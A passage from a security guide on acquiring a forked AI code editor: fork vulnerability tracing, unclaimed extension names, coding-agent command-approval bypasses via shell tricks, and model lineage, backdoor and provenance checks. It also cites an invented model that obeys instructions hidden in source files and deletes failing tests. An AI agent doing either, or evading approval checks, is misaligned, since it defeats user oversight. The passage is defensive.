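The Eclipse Foundation argues that a company with a VS Code fork must either fall behind or pay a team to keep merging updates. The foundation hosts a rival platform, Theia, and wants such companies to switch to it. Still, the experience of Windsurf and Cursor supports the argument. Less than two weeks after Windsurf's October update, its developers were fixing slowness that they blamed on the new VS Code version. Cursor's staff wrote that they wait for VS Code to adopt each Electron version so that Microsoft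 finds the bugs first. They moved to Electron 42 early and had to go back.

Backporting a single fix avoids the large merge, but a company that does it for V8 has to build its own Electron, which may be beyond Deskhand's small team. A recipient who hears that the originator backports fixes should ask for a list of them and try a few of the public attacks. OX's web page would work well because it gives a clear result within seconds.

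When no update is ready, the recipient can cut off access to the faulty code. Removing Deskhand's preview panel would stop strangers' pages from running scripts there. But other parts of the editor also use Chromium. OX lists malicious extensions and README previews among the possible attack routes, so the recipient would have to check those too.

### What a component scan misses

Copied code is the simplest gap. Suppose a Deskhand engineer pasted a few hundred lines from an open-source Markdown renderer into the scaffold and left out the package name. If researchers later find a flaw in the renderer, a scanner that reads manifests will not connect the flaw to Deskhand. Some tools compare fingerprints of source files with those of known open-source code, which catches exact copies but can miss rewritten ones.

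Renaming a whole product has the same effect. Tenable describes CVE-2025-54136, which let attackers run code through configuration changes that Cursor did not verify. If a company sold Cursor's code under another name, a scan would not match the product to this CVE.

Approval rules can fail even when every component is current. In September 2026, Devin's developers fixed CVE-2026-81376, a flaw in Restricted Mode, which limits what an untrusted project can do. Restricted Mode blocked certain project settings written in dotted form, as in `tool.autoRun`, but not the same settings written in nested form, with `autoRun` inside `tool`. To find a flaw like this, a recipient has to try to get around each rule. The same goes for prompts and unsafe defaults.

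Inherited configuration is easy to overlook because it can be harmless in the original product. VS Code has a list of extensions that it recommends to users. For example, it suggests the Azure Pipelines extension when a user opens a file called `azure-pipelines.yaml`. The list refers to extensions in Microsoft's marketplace, whose licence bars other companies' editors. Forks therefore use Open VSX, a separate registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, but many kept Microsoft's list.

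Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that some of the recommended extensions did not exist on Open VSX, where anyone could register their names. An attacker could have uploaded malware as `ms-ossdata.vscode-postgresql`, and the editors would have recommended it to every user with the PostgreSQL database installed. Koi, the security firm that discovered this risk, registered six of the names and uploaded empty extensions described as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway.

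Koi reported the problem to Google, Cursor and Windsurf in November 2025. Cursor fixed it by 1 December. Windsurf never replied. Google closed the report twice as "Won't Fix", then accepted it after Koi explained again that an attacker needed only their own account. Google removed 13 extensions from Antigravity's list on 26 December. Koi then pointed out others that were still there, and Google marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026.

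No component scan would have caught this, because the missing extensions were not in the product and had no versions to match. A recipient can catch it by extracting every outside name from the configuration, including extension names, package names, web domains and update addresses, and looking up who controls each one. For Deskhand this might take a day. Any name that nobody owns is a flaw, even if it has caused no trouble so far.

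Cleaning up the list solves only part of the problem. In July 2026, Pluto Security reported that when users import their extensions from VS Code, forks download them again from Open VSX by name. Its researchers registered a real extension's unclaimed name on Open VSX, then imported the extension into Cursor, which installed their version without a warning. They also found that throwaway accounts had already taken 150 popular names. None of the uploads contained malicious code, but editors update extensions automatically by default, so the account holders could have added some later. Open VSX removed the uploads. Devin Desktop has since added a setting that lets a company restrict its staff to a marketplace of its choice. Companies could use it to avoid Open VSX, but it wouldn't help individual users.

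### What should delay a transfer

A scan of an editor like Deskhand can return a hundred matches, and a buyer who insists on resolving them all will never close the deal. For each match, the most important questions are whether a stranger could use the flaw against customers today and whether anyone can stop that without a major update.

| Finding in Deskhand | When to deal with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
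| Attackers already exploit a flaw that the preview panel exposes | Before the transfer | The originator can switch off the panel now and update Electron later |
| The editor recommends an extension whose name nobody owns | Before the transfer | Removing the recommendation is quick, and anyone could claim the name tomorrow |
| The installer contains a program that nobody can identify | Before the transfer | The originator's staff are the people most likely to know what it is, and they may leave |
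| Electron is out of support, but no known attack works on Deskhand | Agree on the cost and a date before signing; finish before the first release under the new name | The merge could take months, and its cost affects the price |
| A severe flaw is in a feature that no tool or user can reach | Afterwards | A new tool could make it reachable, so the recipient should record the reason for waiting |
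| A vulnerable package runs only in the originator's tests | Afterwards, but before running those tests on the recipient's network | Customers never receive it |

Postponing the deal doesn't protect Deskhand's existing customers, who are already running the vulnerable version. If the originator has two engineers and the buyer has fifty, a delay may leave those customers exposed for longer. The buyer can make an urgent fix a condition of closing, which gives the originator a reason to do it quickly. If the originator can't fix it in time, the buyer may do better to close on schedule, switch off the dangerous feature on the first day and hold back new releases. Someone who forks Deskhand's editor has no closing date and no customers yet, so every "before the transfer" item becomes a condition for the first release.

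The buyer should also repeat the matching just before closing, which takes minutes once the SBOM exists. A scan on 5 June 2025 would have found that Electron 34.5.8 was one day old and fully supported. Six weeks later, it had a publicly known flaw with a score of 8.8, and Electron's developers were no longer fixing that version.

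## Tracing flaws through a fork's history

A component scan can miss flaws in a renamed fork such as Deskhand's editor, but the fork's Git history offers another way to find them. Git stores every change as a *commit*, linked to the commit before it (its *parent*), and a fork normally keeps all the commits from before the split. Anyone who knows which commits introduced and fixed a flaw can check whether the fork has the flaw but not the fix.

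### Why vulnerability databases miss forks

Git identifies each commit by a *hash*, a long string calculated from the commit's contents and its parents. For many flaws in open-source code, the OSV database records a repository, the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it. OSV's software copies that repository and lists the commits between those two as vulnerable. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) points out that commits a fork's developers make after the split have hashes that don't exist in the original repository, so the list omits them. Someone who looks up one of these commits gets no results, just as they would for safe code.

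Their example is PANDA, a tool for analysing programs as they run. It began as a fork of QEMU, which emulates computers, and its developers have rarely merged QEMU's changes in more than a decade. QEMU's developers fixed a high-severity flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA's history doesn't include the fix. The CVE lists only QEMU's repository, so OSV flags the old commits that the two projects share but none that PANDA's developers added later.

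Forks can be hard to find. GitHub labels a project as a fork only if someone clicked the "fork" button, but people also copy projects to other sites or upload them again as new ones. Lefeuvre and colleagues count two repositories as forks of each other if they share at least one commit. They find these forks through Software Heritage, a public archive of more than 400 million projects. It stores each commit only once, however many repositories contain it, so the histories of related forks are connected in one graph.

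### Following a flaw forward

The algorithm starts at the commit that introduced the flaw and walks forward through every commit built on it. It marks a commit as patched if the commit is a fix or has a patched parent. Every other commit it reaches is potentially vulnerable.

Suppose the flaw entered Deskhand's upstream at U2, Deskhand's developers forked the editor after U3, and the editor's own developers fixed the flaw at U5:

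```
upstream   U1 -- U2 -- U3 -- U4 -- U5 -- U6
               (flaw)    \        (fix)    \
fork                      F1 -- F2 -- F3 -- M
```

The walk starts at U2. U3 and U4 are vulnerable because neither is a fix and neither has a patched parent. U5 is the fix, and U6 is patched because its parent is U5. F1, F2 and F3 descend from U3 but not from U5, so all three are vulnerable. If Deskhand's developers stop at F3, their customers have the flaw.

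M is a merge, a commit with two parents, in this case F3 and U6. One patched parent is enough, so M is patched. The label can be wrong in either direction, though, depending on what the developers do after F3:

| What Deskhand's developers do after F3 | Label on the fork's latest commit | Is the flaw still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Merge U4 | Vulnerable | Yes, because U4 came before the fix |
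| Merge U6 | Patched | No |
| Copy the fix from U5 by hand | Vulnerable | No, so this is a false alarm |
| Merge U6, but keep their own version of the faulty lines | Patched | Yes, so the algorithm misses it |

The false alarm happens because the algorithm uses only the links between commits, not the code in them. When a developer retypes a fix in the fork, the new commit's hash isn't on the list of fixes and its parent, F3, is vulnerable, so the algorithm labels the commit vulnerable. It also mislabels all later commits in the fork until someone merges the upstream fix.

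Git has two partial ways to identify a fix copied from one branch to another. The `cherry-pick` command copies a single commit, and its `-x` option adds the original hash to the commit message, where a program can find it. Git can also calculate a *patch ID*, a fingerprint of the change itself, which identifies exact copies even when the message has no hash. Neither works if the developer had to rewrite the fix to suit code that had changed since the split, so someone has to read those fixes.

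The missed flaw is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at it.

A recipient who has the fork's full history can check one flaw in a few minutes. After adding the original project to the same local repository under the name `upstream`, the commands are:

```
git fetch upstream
git merge-base --is-ancestor <flaw> HEAD
git merge-base --is-ancestor <fix> HEAD
git cherry HEAD <fix> <fix>^
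```

`<flaw>` and `<fix>` stand for the two hashes. The second command succeeds if the fork contains the commit that introduced the flaw, and the third succeeds if it contains the fix. The last command compares patch IDs and prints a minus sign if the fork has an exact copy of the fix. If the history contains the flaw but not the fix, the recipient should compare the lines that the fix changed with the same lines in the fork, then try the attack.

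Tracing flaws this way requires the fork's commit history. A licensee who receives a single snapshot of the code can only compare files, and so has good reason to ask for the repository instead. A buyer of a closed-source fork can use the same method once they have access to the private repository.

### How often the alarms are right

Lefeuvre and colleagues started with 7,162 repositories that OSV lists as having had a vulnerability. They found 2.2 million forks across 312 hosting sites with at least one potentially vulnerable commit of their own. In 1.7 million of these forks, the newest commit on at least one branch had no recorded fix.

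Most of these forks are probably personal copies that nobody else uses. Only 1,364 of the 1.7 million had more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and more than 10 forks of their own. The researchers then kept only high-severity flaws in projects that were still active. They also dropped any fork that lacked a file changed by the fix, because the faulty code was probably missing too. This removed 43% of the remaining cases.

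After the researchers removed unreliable database entries and exact copies of fixes, 195 pairs remained, each of one fork and one flaw. One researcher checked each pair by hand, reading the fix and looking for an equivalent in the fork. The researcher found none in 135 pairs, so 69% of the alarms were right, a precision of 0.69. Precision was 0.41 without the patch IDs, which the researchers had not yet built into their large-scale system.

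A single fork accounts for 100 of the 195 pairs in the sample. Leaving out that fork and one other lowers the precision to 0.60.

The audit counted an alarm as right if the fix was missing, whether or not an attacker could use the flaw. The researchers contacted the forks' maintainers and received 13 responses, of which nine confirmed the flaw and four rejected it. For example, the maintainer of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors don't affect it, because the phones use ARM processors. The sample is small, but if those responses are typical, only about half of the original 195 alarms were real vulnerabilities. That rate is still high enough for a recipient with a dozen alarms to check them all, but too low to justify blocking releases automatically.

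Nobody knows how many flaws the method misses, because no complete list exists to compare its results with. The study used data from 2024, so it doesn't include the flaws in coding agents described below.

The responses also show why these flaws last. Sony's maintainers fixed two flaws within days. Most of the others who replied agreed that their fork was vulnerable but didn't have the people to fix it.

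### The Cline family

Cline, the open-source coding agent whose security reports seemed to go unread in 2025, has many descendants, including Roo Code. An early Roo Code README gives the project's previous name as Roo Cline, includes thanks to the Cline community, and quotes built-in prompts that begin "You are Cline". The old names can last for years, even in Kilo, a fork of Roo Code. In October 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11445* (2025) recorded an injection flaw in Kilo's `ClineProvider.ts`. The filename came from Kilo's ancestors, but that doesn't prove the faulty code did.

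At the end of March 2026, the public catalogue gained a series of entries for coding agents with almost the same flaw. The agents all let users approve certain commands in advance, such as `git log`, which displays a project's history. The scaffold checks each command's text against the approved list, then passes it to the shell, the program that runs it. The shell interprets the text by more complicated rules, so an attacker can write a command that passes the scaffold's check but does something the user didn't approve.

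CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-30305* (2026) describes this flaw in an agent called Syntx, whose check did not detect command substitution, a shell feature that runs one command inside another. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30307* (2026) and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-30314* (2026) describe the same failure in Roo Code and Ridvay Code. CVE-2026-30312 and CVE-2026-30313 concern DSAI-Cline. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30313* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, DSAI-Cline's check detected command substitution but not line breaks, so the shell ran whatever followed a line break as a separate command.

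The similar wording of these entries is weak evidence that the agents share the faulty code. The entries for Roo Code and Ridvay Code both describe an attacker "forcing Syntx" to approve a command, so whoever wrote them evidently reused the description of Syntx and left its name in. Independent teams could also easily make the same coding mistake, because checking shell commands by matching patterns is an obvious approach that usually fails.

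Each project's origin needs its own evidence, and for several projects there isn't much. The title of ClaudSkills' directory listing for Syntx, *Syntx Agentic Workforce (Cursor for VSCode and Cline/Roo Features combined)*, is the best public clue to where Syntx came from. Zoo Code, a newer project by former Roo Code contributors, is much easier to trace.

| Project | Evidence of its origin | How far to trust it |
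|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Former name, thanks to Cline's community, prompts that name Cline | Strong; a commit shared with Cline would settle it |
| Kilo, version 5 and earlier | Its developers say it shares git history with Roo Code | Strong, and anyone can check |
| Zoo Code | Its developers say they are continuing Roo Code and have merged its final changes | Strong, and anyone can check |
| DSAI-Cline | The CVE entry links to a repository called `cline-DSAI` | Suggestive, since it is only a name |
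| Syntx | A proprietary product that advertises "Cline/Roo Features combined" | Weak; features can be copied without code |
| Ridvay Code | A CVE description that mentions Syntx by mistake | None |

For a project with a public repository, `git merge-base` will find a shared commit if there is one. A company that wants to license a closed product such as Syntx should ask the vendor which project and commit it started from. If the vendor won't answer, the company can check the installed extension for prompts, setting names or filenames from Cline or Roo Code.

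releasealert.dev's *Secsys-FDU/LLM-Tool-Calling-CVEs* lists the same flaw in two more entries, one for CodeRider-Kilo and one for Axon Code. Both products used a parser designed for Unix to check commands on Windows. If CodeRider-Kilo is a fork of Kilo, as its name suggests, Kilo might have the flaw too. Neither entry mentions Kilo itself, so Kilo's maintainers would have had to notice the resemblance and check.

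### One approval check, four flaws

DSAI-Cline's problem with line breaks resembles one that Roo Code's developers had fixed eight months earlier. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54377* explains that Roo Code split a command at the symbols that normally join commands and checked each piece, but did not treat a line break as a separator. The fix came in version 3.23.19 in July 2025.

If DSAI-Cline's developers copied their check from an older version of Roo Code, they shipped a one-day vulnerability, a flaw that was already public and fixed elsewhere. If they forked Cline instead, Roo Code is a related project rather than their upstream, so merging changes from Cline might never have brought them Roo Code's fix. They could have learned of it only by also following Roo Code's advisories.

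The July fix was also not the last one that Roo Code's check needed:

| Entry | Published | What the approval check got wrong | Fixed in Roo Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54377 | July 2025 | Line breaks | 3.23.19 |
| CVE-2025-58370 | September 2025 | Ways of building a command out of stored variables | 3.26.0 |
| CVE-2025-65946 | November 2025 | A validation error affecting the zsh shell | 3.26.7 |
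| CVE-2026-30307 | March 2026 | Command substitution | No version given |

A fork whose maintainers ported only the July fix would still have had at least two of these flaws at the end of the year. Porting the whole current version of the check would be better. Limiting what an approved command can reach would be better still, because the next gap in the pattern matching would then do less damage.

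An ordinary scanner would have given a fork's maintainers little help with the line-break flaw. GitHub's advisory, Roo Code's *Missing Line Break Validation in Command Execution Tool* (2025), lists the affected package only as "Roo Code", which is a product name, and gives no registry or package name for a scanner to match.

Commercial databases differ in how they fill this gap. For the zsh flaw, Endor Labs lists no affected packages. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) identifies the software by the address of Roo Code's GitHub repository, which doesn't match Kilo or any other fork at a different address. The most useful item for a fork's maintainers is a link in NVD's *CVE-2025-54377* (2025) to the commit that fixed the line-break flaw, because they can look for that commit in their own history.

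The algorithm needs the commit that introduced a flaw as well as the one that fixed it, and Roo Code's entries rarely give the first. In OSV's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), the introducing commit is "0", which means that nobody identified the commit and OSV assumes the flaw was there from the beginning. If Roo Code's history goes back to Cline's first commit, the algorithm would start there and flag Cline and all its forks for a mistake that Roo Code's developers may have made much later.

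OSV's *CVE-2025-58371* (2025) has the same "0" and shows the problem more clearly. The flaw was in an automated workflow that ran on Roo Code's GitHub repository when someone proposed a change. An attacker could have used it to steal the project's secrets or publish a malicious release, but the workflow wasn't part of the agent that ran on users' machines. A fork is exposed only if its maintainers kept the workflow and enabled it.

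MITRE's entry for the March 2026 flaw in Roo Code lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a" and gives neither an introducing commit nor a fix, so the algorithm has no input. A maintainer would have to find the faulty lines in the current code, then search the history for their text with `git log -S` to see when they first appeared.

### When upstream stops

On 20 April 2026, Roo Code (2026) announced that support would end on 15 May, giving users and fork maintainers 25 days' notice. The developers archived the repository on the promised day, making it read-only. By then people had installed the extension more than three million times. Its final version stayed on the VS Code Marketplace without further bug fixes, according to Kilo's *Roo Code shut down. The team is building Roomote* (2026).

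In late August, five more flaws in Roo Code, CVE-2026-81833 to CVE-2026-81837, became public. One involved connections to MCP servers, and others involved README files and the search index. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81837* (2026) describes a flaw in the file-editing tool that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81836* (2026) describes a login step that sent sensitive information unencrypted.

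The person who found the flaws had reported several problems to Roo Code's developers before publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) quotes the reply, in which the developers called Roo Code "a project we no longer support" and discouraged people from using it. No fix followed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81836* (2026) lists a public demonstration of the unencrypted login but no known attacks as of 28 November.

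INCIBE rates these flaws as low severity on the newest scoring scale, so they are not an emergency. But a report of the next serious flaw would get the same reply, and the extension is still easy to install.

The August entries name only Roo Code, up to version 3.51.1. Zoo Code's 3.55.0 continues the same codebase, and Kilo's version 5 came from an earlier stage of it. Their maintainers have to look for each flaw in their own code, though most of the entries name the files and functions involved. If Zoo Code's maintainers write a fix, it won't appear in Roo Code's history, because Roo Code's repository is archived and nobody can add to it. Somebody would have to add Zoo Code's commit to the vulnerability record before a tool like Lefeuvre and colleagues' could recognize it as a fix.

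Roo Code's announcement recommended that users move to Cline, and Amplifying's *Roo Code* (2026) reports that the maintainers also pointed people to Zoo Code. Kilo published a guide for switching to its rebuilt extension, which tells users who prefer the old interface to install the latest version 5 and turn off automatic updates. That stops the new version from replacing the old one, but users then won't get any later fixes to version 5, including security fixes, unless they install them themselves.

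### A routine for maintaining a fork

Someone who takes over Deskhand should put one person in charge of following its upstream, with a deputy for holidays. Once a week, that person reads the upstream project's advisories and release notes, as well as its commits, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. A large project has too many commits to read them all, so it makes sense to start with the folders that contain approval rules, tool definitions, prompts and login code, and to write down the last commit reviewed. The same person should follow the advisories of sibling forks, since a fix may appear in one of them first.

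Frequent small merges are the easiest way to bring in fixes. Kilo released its rebuilt extension in April 2026 and within about three weeks had pulled in 21 releases from OpenCode, its new upstream. A team that waits a year will find far more conflicts, and could accidentally discard a fix while resolving any of them.

When a full merge has to wait, the maintainer should copy only the fix with `cherry-pick -x` and put the CVE number in the commit message. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend including the CVE number for fixes that a maintainer has to rewrite. Adding it takes a few seconds and spares the next owner a false alarm. The maintainer should then add the original attack to the fork's tests.

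Forks often have forks of their own, whose maintainers also need to hear about flaws. A useful advisory gives the repository, the commits that introduced and fixed the flaw, the affected versions and the forks known to be affected, and it indicates whether the flaw came from upstream. If it did, the upstream maintainers and the sibling forks should hear privately before the advisory is published. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so giving the known forks a few days' notice is worth the delay unless attacks have already begun.

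It is better to plan for upstream's end while upstream is still healthy. For a fork of Roo Code, the options in April 2026 were roughly these:

- Follow Zoo Code. Its code is the closest, so merges should be easy, but it depends on a new volunteer team.
- Go back to Cline. It is an established project, but Roo Code's developers had been changing their copy for more than a year, so much of the fork's own work would need rewriting.
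- Rebuild on something else, as Kilo did with OpenCode. This is the most work, and it replaces the old flaws with a new set that needs its own testing.
- Carry on alone, writing every fix in-house.

A small team will probably do best with the most closely related project that is still maintained, provided that somebody there answers security reports. Sending a harmless question to the project's security address is an easy way to find out.

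A fork's maintainers should also decide how they would shut it down. An archived extension can stay on people's machines for years, so the last release could turn off automatic command approval and show a notice that recommends a replacement. They should keep the security mailbox open for a while and have someone forward reports to the forks that are still maintained.

This work takes perhaps a few hours in a quiet week and several days in a bad one. If nobody at the recipient has that time, offering the changes to the upstream project and using its official releases would be safer than maintaining a fork.

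## Establishing which models the product descends from

*Model lineage* is the record of which models and data a model came from, and by what steps. Git records the parent of each commit in a fork, but fine-tuning produces a new file of weights with no record of the original model. If researchers find a backdoor in an open model, the owner of a product that uses a model derived from it will learn of the connection only if somebody wrote it down.

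### A lineage record for Deskhand

Deskhand's installer contains an 8-gigabyte model file, which the company's website calls "our own coding model". Suppose the buyer asks what that means and gets the record below after a week of emails. The model names are invented. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Item | Deskhand's entry |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Fernleaf-14B-Instruct, commit `9b1f...`, file hash `e07c...` |
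| Step 1: fine-tuning | 60,000 coding tasks, May 2025; script and settings kept; output hash `77ab...` |
| Data for step 1 | 41,000 tasks from public code repositories; 19,000 answers from a teacher model |
| Teacher | Tallis, a hosted model, in its March 2025 version; prompts and answers kept |
| Step 2: merging | Weights averaged with those of Fernleaf-Shell, a stranger's fine-tune of Fernleaf, commit `d3a8...`; its training data is unknown; output hash `b618...` |
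| Step 3: compression | Weights stored in 4 bits each instead of 16; output hash `5d20...`, which matches the installer |
| Licences | Fernleaf allows commercial use but bans some uses and requires derivatives to pass on its terms; Fernleaf-Shell's page lists only MIT; the supplier's terms cover Tallis |
| Evaluations | Obeyed instructions hidden in source files in 31 of 200 attempts, measured after step 2 |
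| Known failures | Sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code |

The hashes matter because publishers replace weights without renaming the model, and a flaw may exist in only one version. A hash for the output of each step also lets the buyer tell which of the company's own files have a given flaw.

If someone later finds a backdoor in Fernleaf-Shell, the buyer can go back to the file from step 1, provided somebody kept it, because Deskhand's makers added Fernleaf-Shell in step 2. If Fernleaf-Shell's author added the backdoor after commit `d3a8...`, Deskhand doesn't have it. A flaw in Fernleaf itself would be much worse, because every later step started from those weights.

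The makers ran the 200 attempts in the evaluation entry before compressing the model. Compression changes the weights slightly, so nobody has measured the file that customers run. The buyer should repeat the test on that file.

### Where to write it down

On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, most lineage information is in *model cards*, which are web pages of mostly free text. An uploader can also add tags that a program can read. A tag that begins `base_model:finetune:` links a fine-tuned model to its parent's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these links to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. One base model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants across several generations. The tag gives the parent's author and name but no commit, so the owner of a descendant can't tell from it which version of the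 parent was used.

The CycloneDX format has room for more. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from the security non-profit behind the format, recommends listing a model's parents as "ancestors" in a field called `pedigree`. Each ancestor is a full component with its own version, and can have ancestors of its own. Deskhand's entry, shortened, could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
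  "name": "deskhand-coder-4bit",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d20..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Fernleaf-14B-Instruct",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/orrery/Fernleaf-14B-Instruct@9b1f...",
        "description": "Base model for fine-tuning"
      },
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
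        "name": "Fernleaf-Shell",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/tmoss/Fernleaf-Shell@d3a8...",
        "description": "Averaged with the fine-tuned model"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A program can match either ancestor against a flaw report for that exact commit. The makers have to use the description to record how each ancestor contributed, and a program can't reliably interpret that text. They could add Tallis as a third ancestor, but it would look like another source of weights. OWASP lists fine-tuning, compression, pruning, format conversion and adapters among the reasons to record a pedigree, but not distillation. Its example of an ancestor, a Llama model from Meta, has no commit, which suggests how easily people leave the commit out.

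SPDX 3, the main rival format, is weaker at describing how a model was trained. It puts the whole training process into one text field, and nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that a model can have at most one such entry. General SPDX relationships can still link a model to an ancestor.

The best list of what to ask for is the guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). It covers model hashes, training methods, licences, datasets, known weaknesses and links to known vulnerabilities. It also explicitly counts the models used for distillation as part of a model's lineage. The guidance is voluntary, though laws in some countries may require parts of it.

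*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 document. But every lineage record should adopt its rule that, if a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Deskhand's makers don't know what data went into Fernleaf-Shell, so asking them again is pointless. If they had refused to name Tallis, the buyer could have made the name a condition of the deal.

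| Format | Where the parent goes | Main weakness for tracing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Anywhere in the text, if at all | A program can't search it reliably |
| Hugging Face tag | A link to the parent's page | No version, and no relationship type for a teacher |
| CycloneDX | A list of ancestors, each with a version and hash | No standard label for how each one contributed |
| SPDX 3 | A general link between two packages | All the training steps share one text field |
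| G7 guidance | The model's description | Lists what to include but doesn't define a file format |

For Deskhand, the best choice is probably CycloneDX, with the G7 list as a checklist, because the buyer already has a CycloneDX file for the code.

### How much documentation is missing

About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters. Cards also get shorter with each generation, and a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

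Licences can also change between a parent model and its derivatives. Of 320,065 parent-child links, 14.98% had a different licence at each end. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement, yet the most common changes from it were to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such condition. A recipient therefore can't rely on the licence shown on a derived model's page and has to check each ancestor's.

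These figures include many experiments that nobody uses, so they may make models in commercial products look worse than they are. But Laufer and colleagues could only count descent that an uploader had declared. Missing cards were much more common among models with no declared relatives, and some of those models are presumably undeclared fine-tunes.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights Hugging Face models by downloads, a more relevant measure here. It found that 7% of downloads were of models at least two derivations removed from the original model. For those models, a recipient who checks only the immediate parent can miss the source of a flaw. The researchers had to employ four trained annotators to collect details missing from both the site's data and the model cards.

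### Signatures and abandoned names

Even a complete record is useless if it describes a different file, so the recipient should calculate the delivered model's hash and compare it with the one in the record. A signature adds evidence of where the file came from. The publisher signs the hashes of the model's files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone who held the private key signed exactly these files.

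A signature is not evidence that the lineage record is true, that the training data was clean or that the model behaves well. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not, and the signature will still be valid. CISA likewise says that a signature on an SBOM confirms the document's source and integrity, but that its accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

A signature on Fernleaf also doesn't cover any of Deskhand's later files, because fine-tuning, merging and compression all change the weights. Deskhand's makers would have to check Fernleaf's signature, keep the original file and sign the output of each step themselves.

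Names are much weaker evidence than signatures. Hugging Face identifies a model as `Author/ModelName`. *Model Namespace Reuse*, from Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the abandoned name. According to SecurityWeek, this attack also works on models whose owners moved to a new name, and it can let an attacker run code on the machine that loads the model.

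Suppose Deskhand's build script downloads `tmoss/Fernleaf-Shell` by name every time it runs. The author deletes the account, and a stranger registers `tmoss` and uploads a different model as Fernleaf-Shell. The next build would merge the stranger's weights into Deskhand, and a lineage record that lists only names would still look correct. If the script specified commit `d3a8...`, the download would fail, because the new repository doesn't contain that commit. Keeping a private copy of every ancestor is safer still, because the build would keep working.

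The danger resembles the one posed by unclaimed extension names on Open VSX, and an acquirer can create it by accident. If the acquirer closes a startup's Hugging Face account, an attacker can register the account name, and other companies' products may still download models from it. The acquirer should keep the account open, even if it is empty.

### Composer 2 and its missing parent

When Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026, it did not mention in its launch post that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer called Fynn noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

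Both companies then confirmed it. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. Cursor's later technical report names the base model.

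Moonshot had authorized Cursor to build Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. But a customer who had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5, or had banned it, would have had no reason to check Composer 2. The discovery of the link depended on a leftover identifier that Cursor could easily have renamed.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute used to train Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different measure. A recipient can't work out from either figure how many of the base's flaws survived. Later training can remove one flaw completely and leave another almost untouched, so the only way to find out is to test for each. Composer 2.5 has the same base, so anyone who finds a flaw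 in Kimi K2.5 has at least two descendants to check, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

### Comparing weights

A recipient with no record of a model's origins can start with leftovers like the one Fynn found. The model's configuration file usually names its architecture. Its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, is often an exact copy of the parent's. A match is good evidence of descent but not proof, because unrelated developers sometimes reuse a tokenizer.

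A buyer who holds the weights of both models can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests for whether two models started from separate random weights. Developers normally set a model's weights to random numbers before training, and models that started from different numbers should show no special match between their individual parts.

The tests measure how similar the two models are, then repeat the measurement with altered copies that would have been equally likely if the models were unrelated. One way to make a copy is to shuffle the order of a model's internal units, along with their connections, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original pair is more similar than all of 999 shuffled pairs is 1 in 1,000. This holds whatever data the developers used, and the tests still worked when one model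 had been heavily fine-tuned.

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could do the shuffling themselves, so the paper includes a second test that matches up the models' internal activity. This test also works if the architecture has changed. It can identify the specific parts that two models share, which would help with a merged model. Its p-values aren't exact, but the researchers found that they behaved as if they were.

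A positive result shows that two models are related but not which is the parent. Deskhand's model and Fernleaf-Shell would probably test as related even if the makers had never merged them, since both came from Fernleaf. Investigators have to use release dates and other records to determine which model descends from which.

### Comparing outputs

Weight comparison is impossible when the suspected relative is available only as a hosted model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' answers. To check whether Deskhand's model came from Fernleaf, the buyer would do the following:

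1. Choose several control models that do similar work to Fernleaf but can't be ancestors of Deskhand's model.
2. Generate 3,000 short, random pieces of text, avoiding any with an obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost every model continues it with "be".
3. Give each piece to every model, and record the single most likely next token, which is a word or part of a word.
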